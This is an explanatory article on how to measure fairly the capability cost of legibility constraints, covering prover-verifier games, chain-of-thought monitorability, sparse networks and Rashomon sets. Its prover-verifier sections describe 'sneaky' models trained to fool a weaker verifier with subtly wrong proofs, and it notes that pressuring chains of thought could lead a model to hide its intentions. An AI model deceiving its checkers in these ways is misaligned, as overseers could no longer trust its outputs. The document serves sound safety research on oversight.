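# Measuring the Capability Cost of Legibility Constraints Fairly

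## What is the capability cost of a legibility constraint?

The capability cost of a legibility constraint is the performance that developers give up to meet it. A legibility constraint requires that people be able to understand some part of an AI system, to a stated degree. This part may be the answer the system gives, the reasoning it writes before the answer, or the internal computation that produces both. Interest in such constraints comes from medicine, criminal justice and finance, where a prediction can affect a treatment, a parole decision or a loan, and from AI safety, where researchers want people to be able to check the work of models that outperform them.

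Researchers disagree about how large this cost is and, according to the literature review in *Improving Explanations* (2026), about whether it exists. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, called it a myth that more interpretable models must be less accurate. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs*, trained a language model at OpenAI to write maths solutions that a reader can check. It scored lower than a model trained only to be right. Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, put the difference at 20 percentage points.

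### Output, written reasoning and internal workings

Kirchner and colleagues call a language model's output legible if people understand it well enough to spot any error in it, as when a reader can follow each step of a mathematical proof and would catch a mistake. To test this, they gave human contractors 45 seconds to judge each solution to a grade-school maths problem. The constraint applies only to the finished text, so nobody has to know how the model found the solution. One reason to impose the constraint is that when the researchers trained a model only for correct answers, its solutions became largely unintelligible late in training, though the final answers were still right.

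Many language models also write out intermediate steps before they answer, which researchers call the chain of thought. A legibility constraint on this text requires that a person can read and follow the steps. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) grades legibility from 0 to 4. Gibberish and reasoning in a language other than the user's get a 0, and text that is easy to follow throughout gets a 4. The grade doesn't depend on the quality of the reasoning, so a chain of thought that tries several wrong approaches can still get a 4. Developers can also encourage readable steps during training. In an experiment described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), DeepSeek rewarded a small reasoning model for keeping to one language, because without the reward its text drifted into a mixture of languages. Some models carry their intermediate steps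 forward as long lists of numbers instead of words. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) points out that this limits what people can see even if nobody has trained the model to hide anything.

The standard example of legible internal workings is a small decision tree, a branching series of yes-or-no questions that ends in a prediction. A person can trace any prediction through the tree by hand, as long as it stays small. *Enforcing Interpretability and its Statistical Impacts* (Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy, 2020) therefore gives a cap on size or depth as one way to define the constraint.

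Neural networks need a different cap. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) limited the number of connections. A network's weights are the numbers that set how strongly one unit influences another, and the team forced most of them to zero throughout training. In the sparsest networks, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. In one such network, they could lay out the whole mechanism, made up of 12 nodes and 9 connections, that decides whether to close a Python string with a single or a double quotation mark. One neuron responds to any opening quotation mark, another separates single from double, and a further component copies the type to the end of the string.

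A system can meet a legibility constraint in one of these places and fail it in the others. For example, a model that writes fully checkable proofs may have weights as opaque as those of any large network.

### The parts of a comparison

To measure the cost, researchers must compare a legible system with an unconstrained one. The unconstrained system's result is the baseline from which they measure a gain or a loss.

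*Can We Do Interpretable NLI with Graphs Based on Atomic Propositions?* (2026) uses a very simple design. The task is natural language inference, which means deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The researchers further trained two versions of a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, on this task, one on the raw sentences and the other on graphs extracted from them, which are easier for a person to inspect. They call the drop in accuracy from the text version to the graph version the "price of interpretability". They measure accuracy on a test set of examples kept out of training, so that a model gains nothing by memorising them.

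To make the drop meaningful, the researchers kept everything else as equal as they could: the same starting model, the same optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights) and the same nominal number of passes through the training data. Choices like these, made before training begins, are called hyperparameters. Another is the learning rate, which sets how far each update moves the weights. The match was imperfect, because the two versions did not complete the same amount of training, and the text version ran once while the graph version ran three times from different random starting points.

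Compute is the amount of calculation a system uses. Developers use training compute once, when they build the system, and the system uses inference compute each time it answers. The two can change independently. For example, a model that writes ten pages of reasoning instead of one uses roughly ten times as much inference compute, with no further training.

Much of the work on language models also relies on reinforcement learning. The model produces attempts at a task, a grader scores them, and training makes high-scoring attempts more likely. The score can include a legibility constraint. Kirchner and colleagues scored their baseline on whether the final answer was correct, and their legible model also on how convincing a smaller model found the solution.

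The last concept is the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no other available system beats on capability or legibility without doing worse on the other. Gao and colleagues plotted one. They measured capability by how well a network predicts the next piece of Python code, and legibility by the number of connections in the smallest circuit that still performs a simple task, averaged over 20 tasks. With the total number of weights held fixed, forcing more of them to zero made the circuits smaller and the predictions worse, which is movement along the frontier. Making the networks wider moved the frontier, so a larger network could have both better predictions and smaller circuits. The capability lost for a given degree of legibility therefore depended on how large a network the team was willing to train.

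### A definition

That dependence belongs in the definition. Let $P(s)$ be the performance of a system $s$ on some chosen test, $L(s)$ its legibility on some chosen scale, and $C(s)$ the resources that it takes to build and run. Then

$$\text{cost}(t,B)\;=\;\max_{C(s)\le B}P(s)\;-\;\max_{C(s)\le B,\;\;L(s)\ge t}P(s).$$

$B$ is the budget and $t$ is the threshold, the lowest acceptable degree of legibility. The first term is the best performance achievable on the budget. The second is the best performance achievable on the same budget by a system whose legibility is at least $t$.

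This cost cannot be negative, because every system considered in the second term is also considered in the first. Dziugaite and colleagues build their formal treatment on this observation. They leave interpretability undefined and assume only that someone can sort the candidate systems into interpretable and uninterpretable ones, so the result holds for any criterion. Raising $t$ cannot lower the cost, because a stricter threshold can remove candidates but not add them.

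Thresholds vary greatly in how much text they rule out. Emmons and colleagues graded the chains of thought of five reasoning models on hard problems that the models had solved, and none fell below 2 out of 4. A constraint with $t=2$ would have ruled out nothing in that sample, so it would have had no capability cost there. A constraint with $t=4$ would have ruled out some of the text, and its capability cost would depend on how well the models could do without that text. Two studies of the same models could therefore report different capability costs just because they used different thresholds.

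The compute budget matters just as much, as an example from Dziugaite and colleagues shows. They consider rules such as "(A and B) or (C and D) or E", which join three groups of conditions with "or" and are short enough for a person to read. Even when some such rule fits the data perfectly, no algorithm can find one in a reasonable time (time that grows only polynomially with the number of variables) unless a widely held conjecture of complexity theory is false. But every such rule is equivalent to a long list of small conditions joined by "and", which an algorithm can learn quickly. The long version is much harder to read, since with 100 variables it draws on up to 8 million possible conditions. With unlimited compute, requiring the short form has no capability cost, because both forms make identical predictions, but on a realistic budget the cost may be large.

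### The best system found

Neither maximum in the definition is observable. Nobody can build every system that a budget allows, so a study must also choose a way of searching: which architectures to try, which training methods, which hyperparameters, and when to stop. It then compares the best systems found. If the search on the unconstrained side falls short of the true best by $e_U$ points, and the search on the legible side by $e_L$, then

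$$\text{measured gap}\;=\;\text{cost}(t,B)\;+\;e_L\;-\;e_U.$$

Suppose the best achievable scores are 85 for unconstrained systems and 83 for legible ones, so the true cost is 2 points. Two teams could measure their own systems accurately and still get the cost wrong. One team, with years of experience building unconstrained systems, reaches 84.5 with one of those, gets 75.5 from a quick attempt at a legible system, and reports a loss of 9 points. Another team improves its own legible method until it scores 82.5, compares it with an old unconstrained baseline that scores 80.5, and reports a gain of 2 points.

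One part of this shortfall is what Dziugaite and colleagues call optimisation error, the gap between the error a learner reaches with its compute and the lowest error it could have reached on the same training data. Rudin had a shortfall on the legible side in mind when she asked whether anyone would think it fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with a deep network from 2018. Researchers sometimes acknowledge that their own results may reflect such a shortfall. When training failed for the smallest and largest checking models that Kirchner and colleagues tried, they could not rule out badly chosen hyperparameters, though they suspected deeper reasons.

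The formula also explains why a measured gap can be negative even though the cost cannot. With little training data, a learner restricted to simple models has less room to fit noise and can end up more accurate than an unrestricted one. Dziugaite and colleagues show that this is compatible with everything above. A developer free of the constraint could have picked the same simple model, so a negative gap means that the unconstrained search failed to find it.

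### Points lost or resources spent

A legibility constraint can make a model slower and more expensive to develop as well as less capable. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes* (Leike, 2022) separates the burdens of making a model behave as its developers intend into three "alignment taxes", and the same division applies to legibility. The performance tax is a drop in capability against an unaligned baseline. The development tax is the effort and expense of the work, including researcher time, compute and payments to people who give feedback. The time-to-deployment tax is the delay before the model is ready. *Three kinds of competitiveness* (Kokotajlo, 2020) had earlier made nearly the same distinction, between competing on performance, on cost and on date.

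Leike's figures for OpenAI's early models show how much these taxes differ. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to follow instructions, at first did worse than its baseline on some question-answering and translation tests, but mixing some of the original training data back in removed most of the loss. Leike guessed that the development tax was 5 to 20% of GPT-3's development cost, and thought it would hardly change for a model ten times larger or smaller. The delay was about nine months for GPT-3 but later fell to about three because OpenAI could reuse its data and code.

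In the definition above, the performance tax corresponds to the cost itself, while effort and delay belong in the budget $B$. Studies that count only compute omit effort and delay. For instance, Gao and colleagues spent roughly a researcher-day on each circuit they interpreted by hand, and a tally of training compute would not include that time.

A performance loss can itself appear in either of two units. The obvious one is points lost at equal resources. Leike preferred the other, extra resources for equal capability. If the aligned model needs $T$% more inference compute to get back to the baseline's performance, the tax is $T$%. A model that must always generate two answers and keep the better one pays a tax of 100%. If it needs four answers on a tenth of its tasks and one on the rest, it uses 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3 times the compute, a tax of 30%. (Leike's post gives 40% for this case, which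 forgets to subtract the one answer the baseline would have generated anyway.)

Legibility constraints can greatly increase the compute or time required. Gao and colleagues say their sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute for training and inference as ordinary networks of comparable capability. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that an algorithm that finds sparser, more readable decision trees took up to 100 times as long as the usual method.

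Converting between a gap in points and a multiple of compute requires knowing how performance grows with compute. If each doubling of compute adds $a$ points, closing a gap of $g$ points takes $2^{g/a}$ times the compute. At 2 points per doubling, a 6-point gap takes 8 times the compute and a 20-point gap about 1,000 times. Where performance has levelled off, closing even a 1-point gap may take an enormous multiple of the compute, or may be impossible with any amount.

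OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) shows the cost in both units, compute and capability, in one experiment. Monitorability is how accurately a monitor, typically another model, can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour from what the model writes. The researchers trained models of several sizes and varied how long each one reasoned. A small model that reasoned at length could match the capability of a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor, but it used more inference compute. If the large model had used that extra compute to reason for longer, it would have been slightly more capable than the small one. The cost of choosing the small model can therefore be measured as extra compute at equal capability or as a small loss of capability at equal compute. OpenAI calls both a "monitorability tax".

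The tolerable size of the tax depends on the use. Leike thought that even 10% might be prohibitive for a company whose customers can easily switch to a competitor. He thought a much larger tax would be tolerable for AI systems that do safety research. If the untaxed compute for that research came to 1% of the cost of developing a new model, a 1,000% tax would raise it to only 11%.

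## How can the same task show a large cost and no cost?

In 2024, Kirchner and colleagues trained a single model to solve grade-school maths problems in a way that a weaker reader could check, and found that legibility cost about 20 percentage points. In 2026, Kim and Lee found a cost of only 0.1 percentage points on grade-school maths when they trained one model to solve the problems and another to rewrite its solutions. Both results can be right, because the two teams constrained different text. The 2024 model had to reason in legible form, whereas the 2026 solver could reason in any form because a second model wrote the legible justification afterwards.

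### Provers and verifiers

The 2024 method comes from interactive proofs, a branch of complexity theory that studies how a weak checker (the verifier) can test the claims of a powerful problem-solver (the prover). A verifier that could never solve a problem alone may still be able to follow a good solution and reject a bad one. Kirchner and colleagues used GPT-4-family models for both roles. According to OpenAI's short summary of the work, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the prover's pretraining took about 1,000 times as much compute as the verifier's. The verifier served as a proxy reader. The team trained the prover to write for it, then tested whether people also found the solutions easier to check.

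An ideal prover and verifier would have two properties. Let $\pi(x)$ be the prover's solution to problem $x$, and let $v(x,z)$ be the verifier's verdict on a solution $z$, with 1 for accept and 0 for reject. Completeness means that the prover is always right and always convincing:

$$\text{for every } x:\quad \pi(x)\text{ is correct and } v(x,\pi(x))=1.$$

Soundness means that no prover $\pi'$ from the same family of models can get a wrong answer accepted:

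$$\text{for every } x \text{ and } \pi':\quad \pi'(x)\text{ is incorrect}\;\Rightarrow\; v(x,\pi'(x))=0.$$

"Correct" here refers only to the final answer. A solution that reaches the right number through a faulty step counts as correct.

Real networks don't achieve completeness or soundness, so Kirchner and colleagues settled for a prover that is usually right and a verifier that accepts most correct solutions and is hard to fool with limited effort. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) distinguishes guarantees that limit false acceptance whatever strategy the prover uses from guarantees about average error over a set of tasks. Kirchner and colleagues prove that completeness and soundness hold exactly when an idealised version of their game is in equilibrium, but training isn't guaranteed to reach that equilibrium. Their practical evidence for soundness is that particular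 attacks on the verifier needed more training steps to succeed in later rounds.

In each round, the verifier first learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using solutions written by the starting model and by the provers of earlier rounds. The prover then learns by reinforcement learning against that verifier, with a prompt that randomly assigns it a helpful or sneaky role. It earns reward for convincing the verifier with correct solutions in the helpful role and incorrect ones in the sneaky role. The sneaky solutions join the verifier's training data for the next round, so a trick that fooled the verifier in one round tends to fail in later ones. Both models restart from their original weights every round, and only the verifier's data change.

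The tricks became subtler as training went on. In one problem, Aliya is 3, Shawna is three times as old as Aliya, and Shawna's father is five times as old as Shawna, so he is 45. A sneaky solution from round 3 multiplies by five at both steps and gets 75, but otherwise reads like an honest solution.

### The 20-point loss

The unconstrained baseline started from the same model as the prover, but the team trained it on correctness alone. Its solutions first grew longer, because the model had learned to solve each problem in several ways, and then became unintelligible.

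To measure how much this mattered to a reader, the team collected about 16,000 judgments from 75 contractors, who worked within the 45-second limit and without a calculator or scratch paper. Half the solutions they judged were correct. The team left out problems on which a prover's sampled solutions were all correct or all incorrect, about a third of the problems in each round, so the results give little evidence about the easiest and hardest ones. OpenAI reports that people made nearly twice as many errors on the highly optimised solutions as on less optimised ones. The contractors did about as well on the helpful prover's solutions from the end of training as on the starting model's.

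The helpful prover also solved more problems than the starting model, but fewer than the baseline. Kirchner and colleagues show the accuracies only in charts, but Kim and Lee give them as 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the baseline. According to OpenAI, the helpful prover kept half of the improvement from training for correctness alone, which would put the starting model at about 40%. Kirchner and colleagues called the shortfall a "legibility tax", adapting a term from *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*.

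They also warned that their measurement might be too pessimistic, partly because they could have stopped training the baseline earlier. An earlier checkpoint, meaning an intermediate version of the model from training, would have been less accurate but more legible. Under the earlier definition of cost, such a checkpoint counts as a legible system if it passes the threshold. Suppose the baseline had reached 68% before its solutions became harder to judge than the helpful prover's. The cost would then have been at most 12 points instead of 20, without a verifier. The team showed contractors the baseline's solutions after 3,000 and 7,000 training steps, but knew of no principled way to choose a stopping point for legibility.

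The reward may also have held the helpful prover back. For each problem, the prover writes a batch of solutions, and the training code subtracts the batch's average verifier score from each solution's score. In the helpful role, a correct solution that scores above average earns the difference as its reward, and an incorrect one earns the negative of the difference. Every other solution gets −1, correct or not. If the verifier scores a correct solution just below average and an incorrect one 0.2 above, the correct solution gets −1 and the incorrect one gets −0.2, so this update favours the wrong answer.

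The team chose that reward because it worked best for legibility. They also tried one that puts correctness first, but the verifier didn't become steadily harder to fool. They hypothesise that the helpful and sneaky provers developed different styles, so the verifier could learn to recognise the style instead of looking for errors. A very small classifier could tell the two provers apart throughout that training. They say they may have tuned this version badly, and they did not run the human test on it. It is still unknown how accurate a legible prover could be under a reward that never prefers a wrong answer.

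Another handicap was that the same network had to learn to be both the helpful and the sneaky prover, while the baseline had only one role to learn. The helpful prover's accuracy fell towards the end of each round, possibly because the network was also learning to be sneaky. The contractors judged solutions from each round's last checkpoint, after any such fall.

Tuning was also limited. The team mainly adjusted the share of each earlier round's solutions in the verifier's training data. They did this for one size of verifier and judged the settings by whether the verifier became more robust, rather than whether the prover became more accurate. For most other settings, they used the defaults from ChatGPT's post-training.

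These points all suggest that a better search would have found a more accurate legible prover. The baseline's accuracy dropped sharply at 8,000 steps because its solutions had reached the maximum length, so it too might have improved further with a higher limit. But solving each problem in several ways takes extra inference compute, and the comparison did not control for solution length. Some of the baseline's lead may therefore come from writing more, which a legible prover could also do.

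### Solving first and explaining afterwards

Kirchner and colleagues' main explanation for a possible overestimate was that the prover's solution served as both its working and its finished proof, so training the proof to be legible also constrained the working. They suggested using two models instead, one that reasons for maximum accuracy and another that turns the reasoning into a justification people can check. They also had a safety reason, which was that putting direct pressure on a model's chain of thought could encourage it to hide its intentions.

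Kim and Lee, at the Korean university KAIST, put the suggestion into practice. They trained a solver on correctness alone, then kept it fixed while they trained a translator to rewrite its solutions. Both started from the language model Llama-2-7b-chat, and the verifier was a smaller model, Qwen2-1.5B. In the faithful role, the translator writes a convincing proof of whatever answer the solver gave. In the sneaky role, it receives the correct answer in its prompt and writes a convincing proof of a different one. Training ran for eight rounds.

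Kim and Lee also changed the definition of completeness. The original definition requires the prover to be right about every problem, so any mistake counts against its legibility as well as its accuracy. Theirs requires only that the verifier accept the proof whenever the answer is correct. A model can then be wrong about many problems and still be perfectly checkable, as long as the verifier rejects its wrong answers. The change is sensible because measuring a trade-off between capability and legibility requires scoring them separately.

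For comparison, the pair also re-implemented the original game with the same Llama model as the prover. They tested all the systems on 1,024 problems.

| System | Text written for each problem | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | A solution | 9.6% |
| Trained solver | A solution | 57.0% |
| Solver and translator | A solution, then a proof | 56.9% |
| Re-implemented prover | A proof | 22.3% |

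The translated system lost 0.1 points, or one test problem, which is too small a difference to distinguish from chance. The re-implemented prover scored 34.7 points below the solver, compared with 20 points for the original prover. It kept only about 27% of the solver's improvement over the base model, while the original prover kept half.

The re-implementation is a poor guide to how well the original method can work. Kim and Lee used smaller models, a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, a different training objective for the verifier and different prompts. They also gave the sneaky prover the correct answer to speed up training. They stopped after round 4, in which the sneaky prover trained for eight passes through the data without matching the helpful prover's verifier score. Any of these changes could have affected the 22.3%.

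### Two constraints and two costs

The translated system was about as accurate as the solver alone, so attaching a legible justification to an answer that a model had already reached had almost no effect on accuracy. It did require more inference compute. The solver can write up to 2,048 tokens (words or pieces of words) for each problem, and the translator can write up to 2,048 more. If the proof is as long as the solution, the system generates twice as much text as the solver alone and uses roughly twice the inference compute. With that extra compute, the solver could have made a second attempt or checked its work, and might have scored above 57.0%.

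Comparing the re-implemented prover with the solver gives an estimate of the cost of reasoning legibly, because this prover has to work out the answer in the same text that the verifier reads. Kim and Lee acknowledge that it had no chance to reason before writing the proof, and that this could be another main cause of its low accuracy.

Whether the missing step is a flaw depends on which capability cost we want to measure. If all of the model's reasoning has to be legible, a private scratchpad would break the constraint, but the prover should be free to write as much legible reasoning as the solver and translator write together. If only the finished proof has to be legible, the prover should have a scratchpad, because the solver in effect provides one for the translator.

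For the same reason, the gap between 56.9% and 22.3% does not show that using two models avoids a cost that a single model would incur. The two systems differ in their constraint, compute and training. A single model that reasons privately and then writes a proof might do as well as the solver and translator. Kim and Lee list that experiment as future work.

The two costs do have a fixed order. Any system whose whole reasoning is legible can present that reasoning as its justification, but a system with a legible justification may have reasoned illegibly. The stricter constraint leaves fewer systems to choose from, so at the same threshold and budget

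$$\text{cost}_{\text{reasoning}}(t,B)\;\ge\;\text{cost}_{\text{justification}}(t,B)\;\ge\;0.$$

It can therefore be true both that requiring legible reasoning lowers accuracy by 20 points and that requiring a legible justification doesn't lower it. To contradict the 2024 result, Kim and Lee would have needed a model that reasons legibly and is still as accurate as their solver. The one model in their experiment that had to reason legibly was much less accurate.

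Which of these costs matters depends on the purpose of the constraint. Kirchner and colleagues wanted readers to be able to tell whether a solution is right, and a translator can serve that purpose. It is much less useful to an overseer who wants to know how the model reached its answer. Kim and Lee call a translation faithful if it ends in the same answer as the solver's solution. They also prompt the translator to keep the solver's reasoning, but the reward has no term for this, so a translator could discard the solver's argument and write a new one.

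Later work suggests that stronger models' reasoning can be harder for weaker models to use. In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) gave weaker models incomplete reasoning from 12 reasoning models and measured how well they could finish the tasks. Across 84,000 pieces of reasoning, those from the highest-performing models ranked among the least useful. This fits the finding that training for correctness can make solutions harder to follow. The study does not measure how much capability a model would lose by being made more legible, because it compares existing models rather than versions of one model with and without a legibility constraint.

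### Are the translated proofs legible?

The accuracy of 56.9% is not evidence that they are, because the translator's prompt includes the solver's final answer and an instruction to end with it. On the test problems, the translator's answer matched the solver's 99.8% of the time, so the two accuracies could hardly have differed. A translator that wrote nonsense and then copied the answer would also have scored about 57%.

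Kim and Lee did not test legibility with people, and they do not report how often the verifier accepted wrong answers or rejected right ones. As evidence of progress, they report that the sneaky translator needed more training steps to find convincing false proofs in the second round than in the first, which suggests that the verifier had become more robust. They also report that the faithful translator's proofs became shorter and more structured over the rounds.

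Shorter proofs are not always easier to check, as one of the paper's examples shows. A library lent 42 books yesterday and three times as many today, and the question asks how many it lent in total. Before training, the faithful translator wrote a wordy proof that included the final sum, 42 + 126 = 168. By round 8, its proof gave yesterday's 42 and today's 126, then the answer, 168, without showing the addition. The sneaky translator's round 8 proof has the same two steps but gives the answer as 126. To tell the true proof from the false one, a reader has to notice that the question asks for a total and do the addition.

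Most people could do that within 45 seconds, and one example can't show how legible the proofs are in general. But in a harder problem, the omitted step could be the one that most needs checking. Without a measurement of legibility, the threshold at which the 0.1-point loss occurs is unknown, and with a low enough threshold, no constraint causes a loss.

The translator could also fail on harder problems in a way that accuracy would not reveal. Kirchner and colleagues give the example of recognising a face, which people do easily but struggle to justify in words. On such a task, a translator could still copy the right answer, so its accuracy would not fall, but readers would have no good reason to accept what it wrote.

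### When the solver is wrong

The solver got 43% of the test problems wrong, and the translator had to write proofs of those answers too. Kim and Lee point out that in these cases the faithful and sneaky translators are both trying to get a wrong answer accepted. This does no harm in their idealised game, where the verifier rejects every wrong answer however well the translator argues for it. The rejection even helps the reader by showing that the solver made a mistake. With an imperfect verifier, the outcome depends largely on what the reward encourages.

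During training, the translator writes four proofs of each solver answer, and the training code rescales their verifier scores to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. When the solver is wrong, a faithful proof with an above-average score $v'$ gets a reward of $-v'$, while a proof with a below-average score gets −2. Among the above-average proofs, more convincing ones therefore get lower rewards. But none of the four rescaled scores can be higher than about 1.7, so even the most convincing proof of a wrong answer gets a better reward than a below-average one. The best reward goes to a proof that scores just above average. This could teach the translator to defend wrong answers moderately well.

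The translator also gets −2 for changing the answer, even from a wrong one to the right one. Writing out an argument step by step can expose a mistake, but this translator has no incentive to correct one it finds. In the original game, the helpful prover could change its answer freely because its reward depended on the correct answer, not on agreement with another model.

The effect on a reader depends on more than accuracy. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are correct, $r$ the share of correct answers that the reader accepts and $f$ the share of wrong answers that she accepts. The proportion of accepted answers that are correct is then

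$$\frac{a\,r}{a\,r+(1-a)\,f}.$$

With $a=0.57$ and $r=0.95$, if a reader accepts 10% of the wrong answers, about 93% of the answers she accepts are correct. If persuasive proofs lead her to accept half of the wrong answers, that figure drops to about 72%. The system's accuracy is 57% in both cases, so comparing accuracy would show no difference.

The same arithmetic can make the 2024 loss look smaller. Suppose readers misjudge 15% of the helpful prover's solutions and 30% of the baseline's, whether the solutions are right or wrong. These rates are invented, but their ratio is close to the near-doubling of errors that OpenAI reports. With accuracies of 60% for the helpful prover and 80% for the baseline, readers would correctly accept the helpful prover's answers to 51% of problems and the baseline's answers to 56%. They would wrongly accept answers to 6% of problems from each. For someone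 who acts only on accepted answers, the 20-point loss would shrink to 5 points.

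## Can a legibility constraint cost nothing?

The capability cost cannot be negative, because legible systems are a subset of all systems, yet studies often measure a gap of zero or less. Sometimes this happens because a legible system is as good as any other. It can also happen because the best legible system is worse in principle but easier to find with the available data.

### Approximation and estimation error

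Dziugaite and colleagues separate the two explanations with a standard tool of statistical learning theory. Let $R(h)$ be the risk of a classifier $h$, the probability that it misclassifies a new case. Let $\mathcal{H}$ be the set of classifiers a developer will consider, and $\mathcal{H}_I$ the interpretable ones among them. The approximation error of a set, $R^\star(\mathcal{H})$, is the risk of its best member, and more data cannot reduce it. The developer chooses a classifier $\hat h$ from $\mathcal{H}$ using a limited training sample, and usually does not find the best one. The extra risk, $E(\mathcal{H})=R(\hat h)-R^\star(\mathcal{H})$, is the estimation error.

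Imposing the constraint changes the risk by

$$R(\hat h_I)-R(\hat h)=\big[R^\star(\mathcal{H}_I)-R^\star(\mathcal{H})\big]-\big[E(\mathcal{H})-E(\mathcal{H}_I)\big].$$

The first bracket cannot be negative, because of the subset argument. The second is often positive, because a smaller set gives the developer fewer chances to mistake a coincidence in the sample for a real pattern. If the second bracket is larger than the first, the constrained system performs better than the unconstrained one.

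In an invented example, a clinic wants to predict which patients will develop a disease. It sorts them into 1,000 equally large groups by smoking, age, weight and so on, so that 500 groups consist of smokers and 500 of non-smokers. Patients have a 70% chance of the disease in 450 of the smoker groups and a 30% chance in the other 50. Among the non-smoker groups, the chance is 30% in 450 and 70% in the other 50. The unconstrained system is a table with a separate prediction for each group. The legible system is a rule that makes one prediction for all smokers and one for all non-smokers.

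With unlimited data, the table is wrong about 30% of patients and the rule about 34% (0.9 × 30% + 0.1 × 70%), so the constraint raises the error rate by about 4 points. With limited data, the clinic fills in the table with the outcome it has seen more often in each group. If it has seen only one patient per group, it picks the likelier outcome 70% of the time, and the table is wrong about 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 70% = 42% of new patients. To learn the rule, the clinic pools the same 1,000 patients into two large groups, so it almost certainly learns the rule correctly.

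| Past patients per group | Errors of the rule | Errors of the table | Measured effect of the constraint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 34.0% | 42.0% | gain of 8.0 points |
| 3 | 34.0% | 38.6% | gain of 4.6 points |
| 9 | 34.0% | 34.0% | none |
| 25 | 34.0% | 30.7% | loss of 3.3 points |

A study with nine patients per group would report that legibility does not reduce capability, even though the rule's approximation error is 4 points higher in every row.

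The amount of data needed depends on how flexible the set of classifiers is. One measure of flexibility is the VC dimension, the largest number of cases that the set can label in every possible way. It is 1,000 for the clinic's table and 2 for the rule. For a learner that picks the classifier with the fewest training errors, the estimation error is at most on the order of $\sqrt{\text{VC dimension}/m}$, where $m$ is the number of training cases.

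Dziugaite and colleagues use this to explain why published results conflict. When $m$ is far larger than the VC dimension of the unconstrained set, both estimation errors are small, and any rise in approximation error shows up as a loss. With less data, the legible set's smaller estimation error can cancel or outweigh the loss. This doesn't always happen, because even a very flexible set can be easy to learn from on some kinds of data.

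The advantage can also disappear when the unconstrained set contains an almost perfect classifier, because that set's estimation error can then shrink in proportion to $C/m$ instead of $\sqrt{C/m}$, where $C$ measures the set's flexibility and $m$ is the number of training cases. Suppose $C$ is 1,000 for the unconstrained set and 100 for a legible set that contains no such classifier. With 100,000 training cases, and ignoring constants, the estimation error is about 1% for the unconstrained set and 3% for the legible set. The legible set therefore has higher estimation error as well as higher approximation error.

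### Rashomon sets

A more ambitious argument is that the first bracket is often close to zero, meaning that some legible model is nearly as accurate as any model. Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, base this argument on the statistician Leo Breiman's observation that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after a 1950 film in which four characters describe the same crimes differently.

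The Rashomon set contains every model that comes close to the best one:

$$\{f\in\mathcal{F}:\ \hat L(f)\le \hat L(\hat f)+\theta\}.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ is the class of models being considered, $\hat L$ is the training error, $\hat f$ is the model with the lowest training error, and $\theta$ is a tolerance, such as 1 percentage point. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in $\mathcal{F}$ that belong to the set. If the set is large and varied, it probably contains a simple model.

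To show how the size of the set of nearly-best models matters, Semenova and colleagues first treat the simple models as a random draw from the full class. Suppose the class has 100,000 models, 1% of which are nearly as good as the best. Then 526 randomly drawn models give at least a 99% chance that the best of them has a training error close to the lowest true error in the class. If only 0.1% are nearly as good, it takes 5,156 models.

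Nobody chooses legible models at random, and the three researchers call this example artificial. Their more realistic version instead requires every model in the Rashomon set to have a simple model close to it, and a small change in a model's predictions to cause only a small change in its error. The Rashomon set must also be large enough to include whole neighbourhoods of similar models. Each separate neighbourhood then contains at least one simple model.

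The first condition can conflict with legibility. A decision tree predicts a constant value within each region of the data, and with enough regions it can approximate any smooth function. One of the standard results that Semenova and colleagues list guarantees an error proportional to $N^{-1/d}$, where $N$ is the number of regions and $d$ the number of variables. Halving this error takes 4 times as many regions with two variables and 1,024 times as many with ten. A tree that large would still be in the simpler class, but nobody could read it. The argument works best when the outcome depends on a few variables or when the tolerance is large.

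The tolerance also limits the conclusion. With $\theta$ at 1 percentage point, a simple model in the Rashomon set can still have a training error rate 1 point higher than the best model's. In a screening programme for 100,000 people, a difference that large would mean 1,000 extra mistakes.

Measuring a Rashomon set directly is usually impractical, so Semenova and colleagues suggest an easier check. If several very different standard methods reach similar accuracy without overfitting, the set may be large, and a search for a legible model is more likely to succeed. They also measured training error as models became more complex, using decision trees on 38 classification data sets and polynomials on 14 regression data sets. In all 52, the error fell and then levelled off, so further complexity brought little improvement. However, models may already be hard to read by the time the error levels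 off.

### Why noise matters

In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) argue that large Rashomon sets are common because of noise, meaning that the recorded outcome is partly random. For example, whether someone commits another crime after leaving prison may depend on whether they find a job, which is unknown at the time of release.

They argue that noise in the outcomes leads analysts to choose simpler models. Noise makes a model's errors more variable. Suppose a model is wrong in 10% of cases and chance then flips 20% of the outcomes. The model is now wrong in 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 26% of cases, and the variance of its errors rises from 0.09 to 0.19. Performance on the training data therefore becomes a worse guide to performance on new cases. Analysts who test their models on held-out data notice this and switch to simpler ones. On four real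 data sets, the best depth for a decision tree fell as the noise increased.

A larger share of the models in the simpler class perform nearly as well as the best one, mainly because the class contains far fewer bad models. The team observed this on 19 data sets and proved it for decision trees under certain assumptions. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) adds that when outcomes are noisy, models of widely different complexity can belong to the same Rashomon set.

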